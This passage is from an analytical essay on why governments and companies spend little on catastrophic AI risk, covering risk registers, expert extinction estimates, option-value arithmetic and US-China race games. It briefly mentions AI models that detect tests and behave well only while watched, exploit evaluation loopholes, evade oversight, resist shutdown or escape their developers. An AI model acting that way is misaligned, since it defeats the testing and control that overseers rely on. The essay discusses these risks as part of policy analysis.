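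The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, assesses 26 chronic risks using workshops on possible futures instead of probability scores. The AI entry discusses biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation and an arms race between countries, and mentions that AI could help someone design a biological weapon. It doesn't name loss of control. The advice for organisations that want to run their own workshops is to begin by rejecting nothing as too improbable, but also to avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will probably be a mixture. That is sensible for most planning, but it steers people away from considering the one case in which a containment team would matter.

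In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next national risk register would include loss of control of AI. Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office, in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios. So British officials have thought about the danger. But emergency planners, businesses and charities use the national register to decide what to prepare for, and they may never see a scenario that is only on one department's list.

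Foresight units can consider stranger possibilities, partly because nobody has to act on those possibilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) carries a notice that it is "not a statement of policy". The office drew up its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. Policymakers may have seen them sooner, but outsiders who could have challenged them waited two years, while the technology changed a great deal.

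### Paying for something that may never happen

Even with a minister's support, the official has to find funding that lasts. The US Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, and CAISI is now running on temporary funding. A specialist may hesitate to leave a company for a team whose budget could end before its first exercise. Yearly budgets make this work harder but not impossible, since governments can commit for longer, as Canada did with five years of funding for its safety institute.

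The team would also struggle to show results. A hospital can report how many operations it carried out. Suppose, by contrast, that the chance of an AI escape is 0.1 per cent a year and the containment team halves it. The chance of going ten years without an escape then rises from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent, so there will almost always be no escape in that time, whether or not the team was useful.

De Minckwitz called this the inherent problem with resilience. He recommended measuring preparation itself, as the British government does with GovAssure, a scheme for checking how well public bodies protect their computer systems. A containment team could similarly report how quickly it cut off a test system in an exercise. But the team could get very good at the exercise and still fail against a real system that behaved differently.

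Blame makes caution even less attractive. If the risk is 1 per cent over a decade, a minister who serves for two years has about a 0.2 per cent chance of facing the disaster, but is certain to face questions about the cost of precautions. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the head of its disease-control agency lost his job. Some of the anger was about a rare paralysing illness linked to the vaccine, not just the wasted effort. McGuinness uses the word "blame-storming" for when people respond to a failure by looking for the culprit instead of solving the problem. Fear of that should encourage ministers to prepare for a disaster they expect while in office, but it is safer for them to record the risk and order a review if they don't expect to face it themselves.

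Governments also postpone work on dangers that nobody doubts, so the speculative nature of AI risk isn't the only reason for this reluctance. De Minckwitz complained that the government had put back its 2030 target for making public bodies resilient to cyber-attack. By his account, the time attackers need to exploit a weakness had fallen from nine months in 2022 to nine hours. If officials delay even on cyber-attacks, better evidence about advanced AI might not be enough to get the containment team funded.

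Even if the Treasury agrees, someone has to staff the team. Baum (2016) observed that private AI salaries deter experts from entering government. He also thought computer scientists had less of a tradition of working with policymakers than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers. Governments can recruit such people if they make the effort, as AISI did with its hundred or so technical specialists. But CAISI has lost directors, which suggests that governments can easily fail to keep the experts they hire.

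### The case for present harms

Officials could also defend the low priority of speculative risks, which has so far looked like a fault in how government works. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, has published one of the fuller defences. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to making superintelligence the centre of AI policy. They argue that highly capable systems already need governing and that the people these systems harm can be identified. AlgorithmWatch's work includes checking what chatbots told voters in German and Swiss elections and investigating discrimination by algorithms.

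Their most persuasive point is that if governments take superintelligence as inevitable, they will debate only how to make it safe, and citizens will lose the chance to decide whether they want it, who should build it and under what limits. They also suspect that the subject suits AI companies, because a firm can look responsible by funding research on a distant catastrophe, while a rule on discrimination or emotional manipulation might cost it money this year.

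Loi and colleagues direct much of their criticism at the longtermist calculation, in which the lives of future generations outweigh any present injustice. This is a fair objection to some arguments, but it doesn't apply to Shulman and Thornley's, which doesn't depend on future people. Loi and colleagues also object that any probability of an AI catastrophe is an opinion, unlike the odds on a coin. That objection applies to both the longtermist argument and Shulman and Thornley's.

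Loi and colleagues describe another route to disaster that longtermists may be neglecting. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate with other countries, and countries that can't cooperate couldn't deal with an existential threat. They admit that the claim of neglect needs empirical research. But if they are right about the route, protecting rights today also helps prevent disaster, and longtermists and people focused on present problems disagree less than they think.

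The case for putting present needs first is stronger in a poor country. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied 35 speeches and statements on AI by ten African governments and the African Union, along with national strategies from 13 countries. They distinguish proximate safety, which deals with harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased algorithms, from structural safety, which deals with the concentration of power, the loss of democratic oversight and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

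All 13 strategies heavily emphasized economic development. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and as low in six. When governments did discuss safety, they nearly always meant proximate safety, which concerns harms that have identifiable victims and fit existing regulation. Structural safety was almost absent. The ratings rest on the researchers' reading of public documents, so they measure what governments talked about, not what they spent. A government's public statements can also differ from one another. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low.

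Iluobe and Selvan argue that rational prioritising by governments short of money only partly explains why present problems come first. Disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already happening in Africa, and countries that adopt foreign systems and standards now may find them hard to replace. They also argue that technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent.

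Whether a government that spends little on AI risk is setting sensible priorities or neglecting the risk depends largely on what else its money could do. Suppose a poor country of 20 million people can save a life for every $5,000 it spends on malaria nets. Spending $10 million on nets would save 2,000 lives. To save as many of its citizens on average, the same sum spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. An American official who values a life at $10 million could justify the same spending if it lowered that chance by only one in 340 million. The poorer country also has little power over AI developers in California or China, so choosing the nets is sound.

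That reasoning doesn't excuse a government from taking cheaper steps. Sending officials to the international network of safety institutes might cost $200,000 a year, as much as saving 40 lives with bed nets, and would also help with present safety problems. Iluobe and Selvan report that tests designed elsewhere don't reliably work in African settings, and that only one African country belongs to the network. Governments outside the network can't easily ask for better tests.

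Britain and the United States have less of an excuse because they have money and experts, and the United States also has legal power over several leading developers. They may still decide to spend all the money on present harms, but that counts as setting a priority only if someone has compared the alternatives. If a scoring rule excludes the worst outcome, or each department assumes another is handling the risk, nobody has made that comparison, and the government is neglecting the risk even if its budget happens to be right.

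### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics go further and say that warnings of extinction do harm by drawing attention away from present problems. The editors of *Nature* took this view in 2023, when they called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for discussion of "actual risks" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment).

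Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to fit hypotheses to the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

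Reading about existential threats raised participants' rating of AI's capacity to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, it even raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points.

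One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found no such effect, so chance is the more likely explanation.

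The experiments are good evidence that frightening people about extinction does not make them care less about bias or fake videos, but they provide little evidence about officials. A survey respondent can rate both dangers at eight out of ten, but a minister with one free hour or £20 million to spend must choose. Newspapers also have limited space, and because each participant read only one kind of headline, the experiments could not test what happens when stories about extinction displace stories about discrimination. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

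To find out whether concern about catastrophic risks displaces other work in government, researchers would have to track an office's staff hours and budget before and after it took up those risks. AISI dropped its work on bias in 2025, which suggests that one concern can displace another. But bias had become politically contentious by then, and that explains the choice at least as well as fear of extinction does.

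Campaigners have reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages focus on immediate problems such as job loss or damage to mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on campaigns. Concern about jobs may also lead to a jobs policy that does nothing about loss of control.

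### Measures that serve both

Baum argued in 2016 that governments didn't have to choose, because some work helps with both kinds of risk. One of his examples was research on side effects. The methods that stop a military drone from killing civilians may be related to those that would stop a far more capable system from hurting people while it pursued some other goal. He also wanted closer links between governments and AI experts, which would improve policy on both. Several measures that governments have already adopted or discussed have the same double use:

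| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from developers | Officials learn which failures are hurting people | Officials see early signs that systems evade oversight |
| Outside testing before release | Testers find bias, bad advice or help with fraud | Testers find dangerous abilities |
| Protection for employees who raise concerns | Staff can report misuse of personal data | Staff can report alarming results in unreleased models |
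| Backup power and communications | Hospitals keep working in a flood or blackout | An escaped system can do less damage |

The last of these fits how Britain already plans, by preparing for consequences that many disasters share. McGuinness favoured that approach with businesses. He said that managers told about a particular threat decide it probably won't happen to them, but start to prepare when officials ask how they would keep their service running. An official could get backup generators approved this way without persuading anyone that AI might escape. The generators would help in a limited attack but wouldn't prevent a catastrophe too large to recover from.

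Work on present harms and work on long-term risks overlap little in other areas too. An audit of welfare software reveals little about whether a frontier model would resist being shut down, and a containment plan doesn't help someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm. If one office has to do both jobs from a single budget, the money will tend to go to present harms, because they already have victims who complain, unless someone sets part of it aside for long-term risks.

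## Does uncertainty about the danger justify waiting?

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and in a few years people may know much more. That is a good reason to put off expensive restrictions on AI, but not to put off testing models, making developers disclose what they find, or hiring people who understand the results, because that work is how a government learns whether it needs the restrictions.

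### The evidence dilemma

Officials face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so ministers have to decide for themselves whether to act or wait.

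The thresholds for training computing power in Biden's order and the EU's AI Act show how early action can miss its target. Developers increasingly improve models by refining them after initial training and by letting them use more computing power to answer a question. The power used to answer questions doesn't count towards the thresholds, so they have become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

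The effects of waiting can be just as hard to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), nobody can recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards more easily.

The evidence is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyber-attacks, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. They judged from research published before December 2025 that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. But models had become better at working on their own, and more of them could tell a test from real use or find loopholes in an evaluation. Bengio and colleagues thought the evidence insufficient to determine whether such behaviour would lead to loss of control. Their judgement is now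 a year old, and developers have since released more capable models.

A model that can detect that it is being tested can behave well until the test is over, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Officials who wait for proof of danger before acting therefore can't assume they will get it.

### Where the probabilities come from

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Katja Grace, who led the survey, randomly assigned people one of three versions of a question about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute has used smaller groups and more discussion. In its 2022 tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, spent months trying to persuade one another, as Hadshar describes. The institute also paired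 22 people who disagreed sharply, in a project reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The newest figures, from May and June 2026, are in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Who answered | Event caused by AI | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans can't control AI | 10% |
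| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned experts in the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Death of over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
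| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Death of over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% |

Some of these differences come from the wording. A catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than the broader category, yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave a median estimate twice as high. The survey paper also cites a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. Grace doubts that this affects her results much, and points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a researcher who meant one in a million would be more likely to enter 0 or 1 per cent than 5.

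The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people who had chosen to attend an event on AI risk at Harvard, and their median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent. Grace's survey may have the same bias, since only 15 per cent of those invited responded. She tried to limit it by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, and 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 per cent.

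That last check makes it unlikely that worried activists produced the figure. But it also means that people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else, so the shared answer is little evidence of expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, knew little about the core ideas in AI safety. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models, but they learned from human writing, including writing on this dispute, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

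A broad definition of catastrophe explains the most alarming headline about AI risk. A panel of 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025 for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The survey counted a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of privacy as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of more than 800 million people dying by 2030 at 0.08 per cent with slow AI progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress. The two panels may not disagree at all, because they were estimating different outcomes.

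An official who uses one of these numbers therefore has to check what it measures. Jones's 1 per cent is the chance that AI kills everyone. Grace's question also includes permanent disempowerment, and she concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent refers to extinction.

### The case against using them

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should ignore estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a sound theory or a good track record, and that people who forecast extinction from AI have none of these.

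Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. None of them helps much with the main questions, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

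Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk of a disaster no one has seen, as they do with asteroids. No one has seen an impact that wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones, from which they can work out how often large ones happen. Physicists can calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. Similar attempts for AI, such as those that assume it needs as much computing as a human brain, rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address whether people could control it.

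A good record on elections reveals almost nothing about whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event, and the other is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1 per cent. The second forecaster therefore treats a one-in-a-million event as 10,000 times likelier than it is. With a common scoring method, it would still take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

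Critics of these estimates of the danger also suspect that the numbers are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Their deepest objection is that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and a guess that reasonable people can reject isn't a sufficient justification.

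Later evidence supports their point about track records. By 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on those questions and their views on existential risk.

The same results weaken another of their claims, that superforecasters deserve more trust here than AI experts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Being wrong about the speed of AI progress doesn't prove that superforecasters were wrong about the danger. But the 2026 experts thought rapid progress made a catastrophe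 five times as likely, so a forecaster whose low estimate of the danger depended on slow progress should raise it.

### Deciding without a reliable number

Aryeh Englander commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If no one can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that.

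Grace adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because every policy is a bet on what will happen. A minister who spends nothing is acting as though the danger, or the chance of reducing it, were close to zero. Stating the guess at least lets other people challenge it. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus values probabilities partly because they make forecasters accountable. That works for predictions about AI progress, which events soon confirm or refute, but not for predictions of extinction.

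A doctoral researcher in risk assessment gives a more practical answer in a comment on Marcus's blog, arguing that the probability matters only in relation to a particular decision. An official can start with the measure, work out how high the risk would have to be to justify it, and then check whether experts' estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

The $17 million increase requested for CAISI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 200 million. Someone who accepts the concerned experts' estimate of 20 per cent, and treats all of it as a risk of extinction, needs to think the money would remove one part in 40 million of the danger. Someone who accepts the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent needs to think it would remove one part in 240,000. Even if the benefit came 50 years later and the government discounted it at 7 per cent a year, the sceptic would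 need only about one part in 8,000. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, but both people can reasonably support the increase if they think testing does any good.

The result changes for a policy that costs 1 per cent of American GDP for ten years. To be worth the money, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. That is less than half a per cent of the risk the concerned experts estimate, but three-quarters of the risk the sceptics estimate. Whether the policy is justified therefore depends on which estimate is used, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one has a good enough method for choosing.

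### What is waiting worth?

A government can wait to act until it knows more. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value." It is larger when useful information is on its way and when the policy would be hard to reverse. Acting early is worth more when the harm can't be reversed.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous. If it is, it will do $1 trillion of damage unless the government restricts it. The restriction always works, but it costs $20 billion that no one can recover. The government can impose it now or in five years. If the system is dangerous, there is a 10 per cent chance that the damage comes within those five years.

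| Decision | Average cost of damage | Average cost of restriction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | $0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Wait, and find out whether the system is dangerous | $10 billion | $1.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Wait, and find out nothing | $10 billion | $19.8 billion | $29.8 billion |

Waiting is the best choice if the government learns the truth about the danger and the worst if it doesn't, because it then runs the risk for five years and still has to impose the restriction. A $100 million testing programme that revealed the truth would be worth about $18 billion to a government that was going to wait.

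But the tests must be good enough for a clean result to change the government's decision. In this example, that means catching about four in five dangerous systems. If they missed half, a clean result would still leave a 4.8 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion, and the government would restrict the system whatever the tests found. Dangerous models are harder to catch if they can recognise a test, which is an argument for spending on better tests as well as more of them.

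Restricting now would also be cheaper than waiting to learn if the chance of damage in the first five years rose above about 18 per cent. A long lead time between deciding to act and having a working safeguard has a similar effect, because the danger continues while people build the safeguard. If the government could recover half the $20 billion after finding the system safe, restricting now would cost $11 billion on average, slightly less than waiting. Governments should therefore be more willing to impose restrictions that they can lift cheaply.

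### Slowing down while people learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to the speed at which an economy adopts a new technology. It grows more productive faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If the initial probability is μ₀ and a disaster, supposing there is one, arrives at a yearly rate λ, the probability after t quiet years is

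μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

In the paper's example, the initial probability that the technology is dangerous (μ₀) is 20 per cent. If it is dangerous, disaster strikes at a rate (λ) of 0.05 a year, or after 20 years on average. The probability that it is dangerous falls to 8.4 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3 per cent after 40. An industry should switch to the technology once the immediate gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster.

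The best path is to adopt the new technology very slowly. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, no industry should adopt the new one for about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology calls for more caution here because its greater abilities also do more damage when something goes wrong, while a short delay sacrifices little of its long-run benefit. Acemoglu and Lensman specify in the version published in 2024 that this holds when the damage is large.

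Companies would adopt the technology faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or temporarily barring it only from the industries where it could do the most harm.

Their timetable should not be taken literally. They got the 20 per cent by doubling the median from an earlier round of Grace's survey, so it has all the weaknesses of that number. They also assume that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, although they acknowledge that early use might teach people more. Finally, ten years without incident are reassuring only if the technology stays much the same, and a chatbot's good safety record is weak evidence that a successor able to do AI research by itself would be safe.

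Slow adoption is also no longer possible for existing AI. At least 700 million people were already using the leading systems every week when Bengio and colleagues wrote. The advice to start where mistakes are easy to reverse, and leave power grids and weapons until later, still applies. It offers less protection against a system that escapes from its developer's computers before any industry has adopted it.

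### What is worth doing now?

Testing, disclosure and skilled staff are worth paying for on nearly every expert view of the danger. They are cheap, a later government can undo them, and they produce the information that makes waiting worthwhile. Because they help against present harms, they also meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard that a policy should do more good than harm even if the existential risk is negligible. Developers can give officials the most sensitive results in confidence, so disclosure need not help attackers. Governments should hire staff early because they can't train specialists at short notice.

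A short delay before release, long enough for outside testers to examine a model, is also justified in most cases. The developer loses some sales, but publishing a model's weights can't be undone. A permanent ban on publishing weights is harder to defend because it would deprive many people of useful tools over a disputed risk. Justifying an indefinite halt to AI development, or safety spending on the scale Jones considers, requires a high estimate of the danger and real confidence that the policy would reduce it. Current evidence supports neither, though that could change.

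Governments can decide in advance which test results would justify a restriction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* offers an example. The institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how that would change if AI models reached certain scores on particular tests. The experts expected the risk to increase substantially if models reached those scores. Their figures are still guesses, but officials can check whether a model has reached the scores.

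Governments may well restrict AI systems whether or not officials prepare. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came two days after the survey closed, and would have counted as such a restriction if Anthropic had not already released both models.

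## How do rivalry between states and industry lobbying affect the decision?

A government may accept that safety work is worth its cost and still hope that another country will pay for it. That hope helps explain why small states do little about AI risk, but not why the United States does so little. Rivalry explains more, because a government that expects the first country with advanced AI to dominate the rest will think that being cautious means losing. AI companies also spend a great deal to influence the decision, though they don't all want the same thing.

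### Who pays for everyone's safety?

Suppose a $100 billion programme would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. It would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth about $3.4 trillion at $10 million each, so the United States would gain even if it paid the whole bill. A country of five million people would save 5,000 lives on average, worth $50 billion, so paying the whole bill would leave it $50 billion worse off. The smaller country does best if it free-rides, letting the United States pay and getting the same protection for nothing.

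Free-riding can explain inaction by small states, but not by the largest. If a life is valued at $10 million, any country with more than ten million people would gain more than it spent by funding the whole programme itself. Poorer countries place a lower value on avoiding small risks of death, but even at $1 million a life the threshold is 100 million people, and China has 1.4 billion.

Rivalry can still lead large states to do less than they should. The United States and China would each prefer the other to pay, so each may wait while the danger continues. A state that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will also turn down some programmes that are worthwhile for the world, such as the $1 trillion one that Shulman and Thornley think only a coalition should fund. Neither problem comes close to explaining why a testing centre has a budget of only $10 million. Even a country of five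 million people could justify spending that much if doing so lowered the chance of extinction by one in five million.

Uncertainty about how much effort is needed makes cooperation harder. In some laboratory games about climate change, players suffer a disaster unless the group contributes enough to avoid a dangerous threshold. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that contributions collapse when players don't know where the threshold lies, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Nobody knows how much safety work advanced AI needs either. But unlike the players, who need one another's money, the United States could afford the $100 billion programme by itself.

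Smaller states may also avoid supporting strict rules for fear of offending the country that supplies their AI technology. Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that many developing countries depend on the United States or China for this technology, and that middle-sized powers worry about losing access to it.

### When caution looks like losing

According to Chatham House, the main prize in the competition between the United States and China is AI so capable that it would give the winner a strategic advantage no rival could match. A government that believes this will see a year's delay for safety tests as a serious risk, because its rival might use the year to take a permanent lead.

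A simple game shows when that reasoning holds. Two states each choose whether to race or to show restraint, which means building advanced AI only as fast as they can make it safe. If both show restraint, each scores 0. A state that races alone gains a lead worth A, and the other loses L. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Every state that races also adds p to the probability of a catastrophe that would cost each of them D. The scores are:

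- racing alone: A − pD
- restraint while the rival races: −L − pD
- both racing: (A − L)/2 − 2pD

Let a catastrophe cost 100, a lead be worth 5 and falling behind cost 20. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on the danger:

| Risk added by each racer (p) | Racing alone | Restraint while the rival races | Both racing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | −22 | −11.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
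| 8% | −3 | −28 | −23.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 15% | −10 | −35 | −37.5 | Show restraint, whatever the rival does |

At 2 per cent, each state gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each scores −11.5, when both could have scored 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 8 per cent, neither state would break an agreement not to race, because racing alone would leave it worse off. But each would race if it expected the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. At 15 per cent, a second racer adds so much danger that a state should hold back even if its rival races.

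In general, mutual restraint is stable when pD is greater than A, which in this example means a danger above 5 per cent. That condition doesn't depend on L, the loss from coming second. A government that fears a rival's victory but has little wish to dominate others therefore has no reason to break a pact, if it can check that the rival is complying. When it can't check, fear of losing matters. Doubling L to 40 would raise the danger at which a state should hold back, whatever its rival does, from 12.5 to 22.5 per cent.

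Both states have to believe in the danger. If one puts the risk at 2 per cent and the other at 8 per cent, the first will race, and then so will the second. Shulman and Thornley point to a similar problem, the winner's curse. Other things being equal, whoever most underestimates the danger of deploying a system is the most likely to deploy it. Even if most governments and companies judge the risk correctly, the most optimistic one can determine how fast the rest move.

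The size of the prize is also uncertain. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, there would be little reason to assume that the winner still controlled it. This is a serious problem for the race argument, since a lead is worth having only if the leader can use it, and the abilities that make A large may also make p large.

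### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

President Trump's statements fit the top row of the table. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when he rejected the slowdown in September 2026, he conceded that "we can put guardrails" on AI but complained that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". Someone who thinks the danger is near zero needs only a modest prize to favour racing.

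Dario Amodei is as worried about China. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants to keep American controls on chip exports. But he also thinks the danger is serious, which puts him nearer the middle row, where each side's choice depends on the other's. That fits his call for talks with China and his support for White House steps towards a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents to each other. He and Trump disagree much more about the danger than about the rivalry.

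A treaty would be meant to restrain other countries' AI companies as well as American ones. American law can make American systems safer, but it does nothing about a Chinese system that escapes its developer, and in the game a state that shows restraint alone still bears the risk its rival creates. Chatham House overlooks this when it argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its companies through a treaty because it can regulate them at home.

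The evidence on China's willingness to cooperate is mixed. The November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, an official journal, treated loss of control as a threat to human survival. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an interest in rules that would slow the leader. According to Chatham House, China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to a model's confidential weights and training. If so, a pact might fail even if both governments wanted one, because neither could be sure the other was keeping it.

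China's rules are better evidence, because they burden its companies. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The main aim is to control political content, but Beijing would hardly make developers wait for approval if it thought any delay might lose the race. It evidently accepts some delay to prevent harms it cares about. Washington also accepted some delay when it took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. However, the Chinese rules don't apply to research that a company keeps from the public, so they do little to slow the development of more powerful systems.

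Rivalry can therefore explain why both governments resist limits on the pace of AI development. But it is a poor reason to spend little on safety, because a testing centre barely slows development, and a country that wins the race will still need to control its AI.

Safety research could leave two states worse off if they had been holding back together. If it cut the danger each racer poses from 8 per cent to 2 per cent, they would start to race, and their scores would fall from 0 to −11.5. But if they were already racing, the same research would raise their scores from −23.5 to −11.5. The United States and China look much more like two states that are already racing.

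### Why companies buy too little safety

Companies face the same temptations as countries, and they also bear little of the harm if something goes badly wrong. Consider a safety measure that costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. If each life is valued at $10 million, the measure is worth $340 billion to Americans alone. A company worth $1 trillion, roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth in September 2026, can't lose more than that, so the measure is worth at most $100 million to its shareholders, a tenth of what it costs. Counting the lives of 5,000 employees would add only $5 million.

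The same holds for smaller disasters. A company that would pay for only a tenth of the damage from a cyber-attack carried out with its model has reason to spend on prevention as though the attack were a tenth as bad. Mengesha adds that companies resist fixed rules about when to stop because they profit from being first and from keeping their options open. These incentives are the weakness in David Sacks's view, reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that safety is up to developers and that fear of AI is becoming "a panic".

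A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, but Amodei thinks competition can also spread safety practices. When someone turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell those companies why, and he says the others soon take an interest in that practice. This may well work for measures that require little sacrifice. He concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. That is a significant delay in this industry, but hardly enough time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years.

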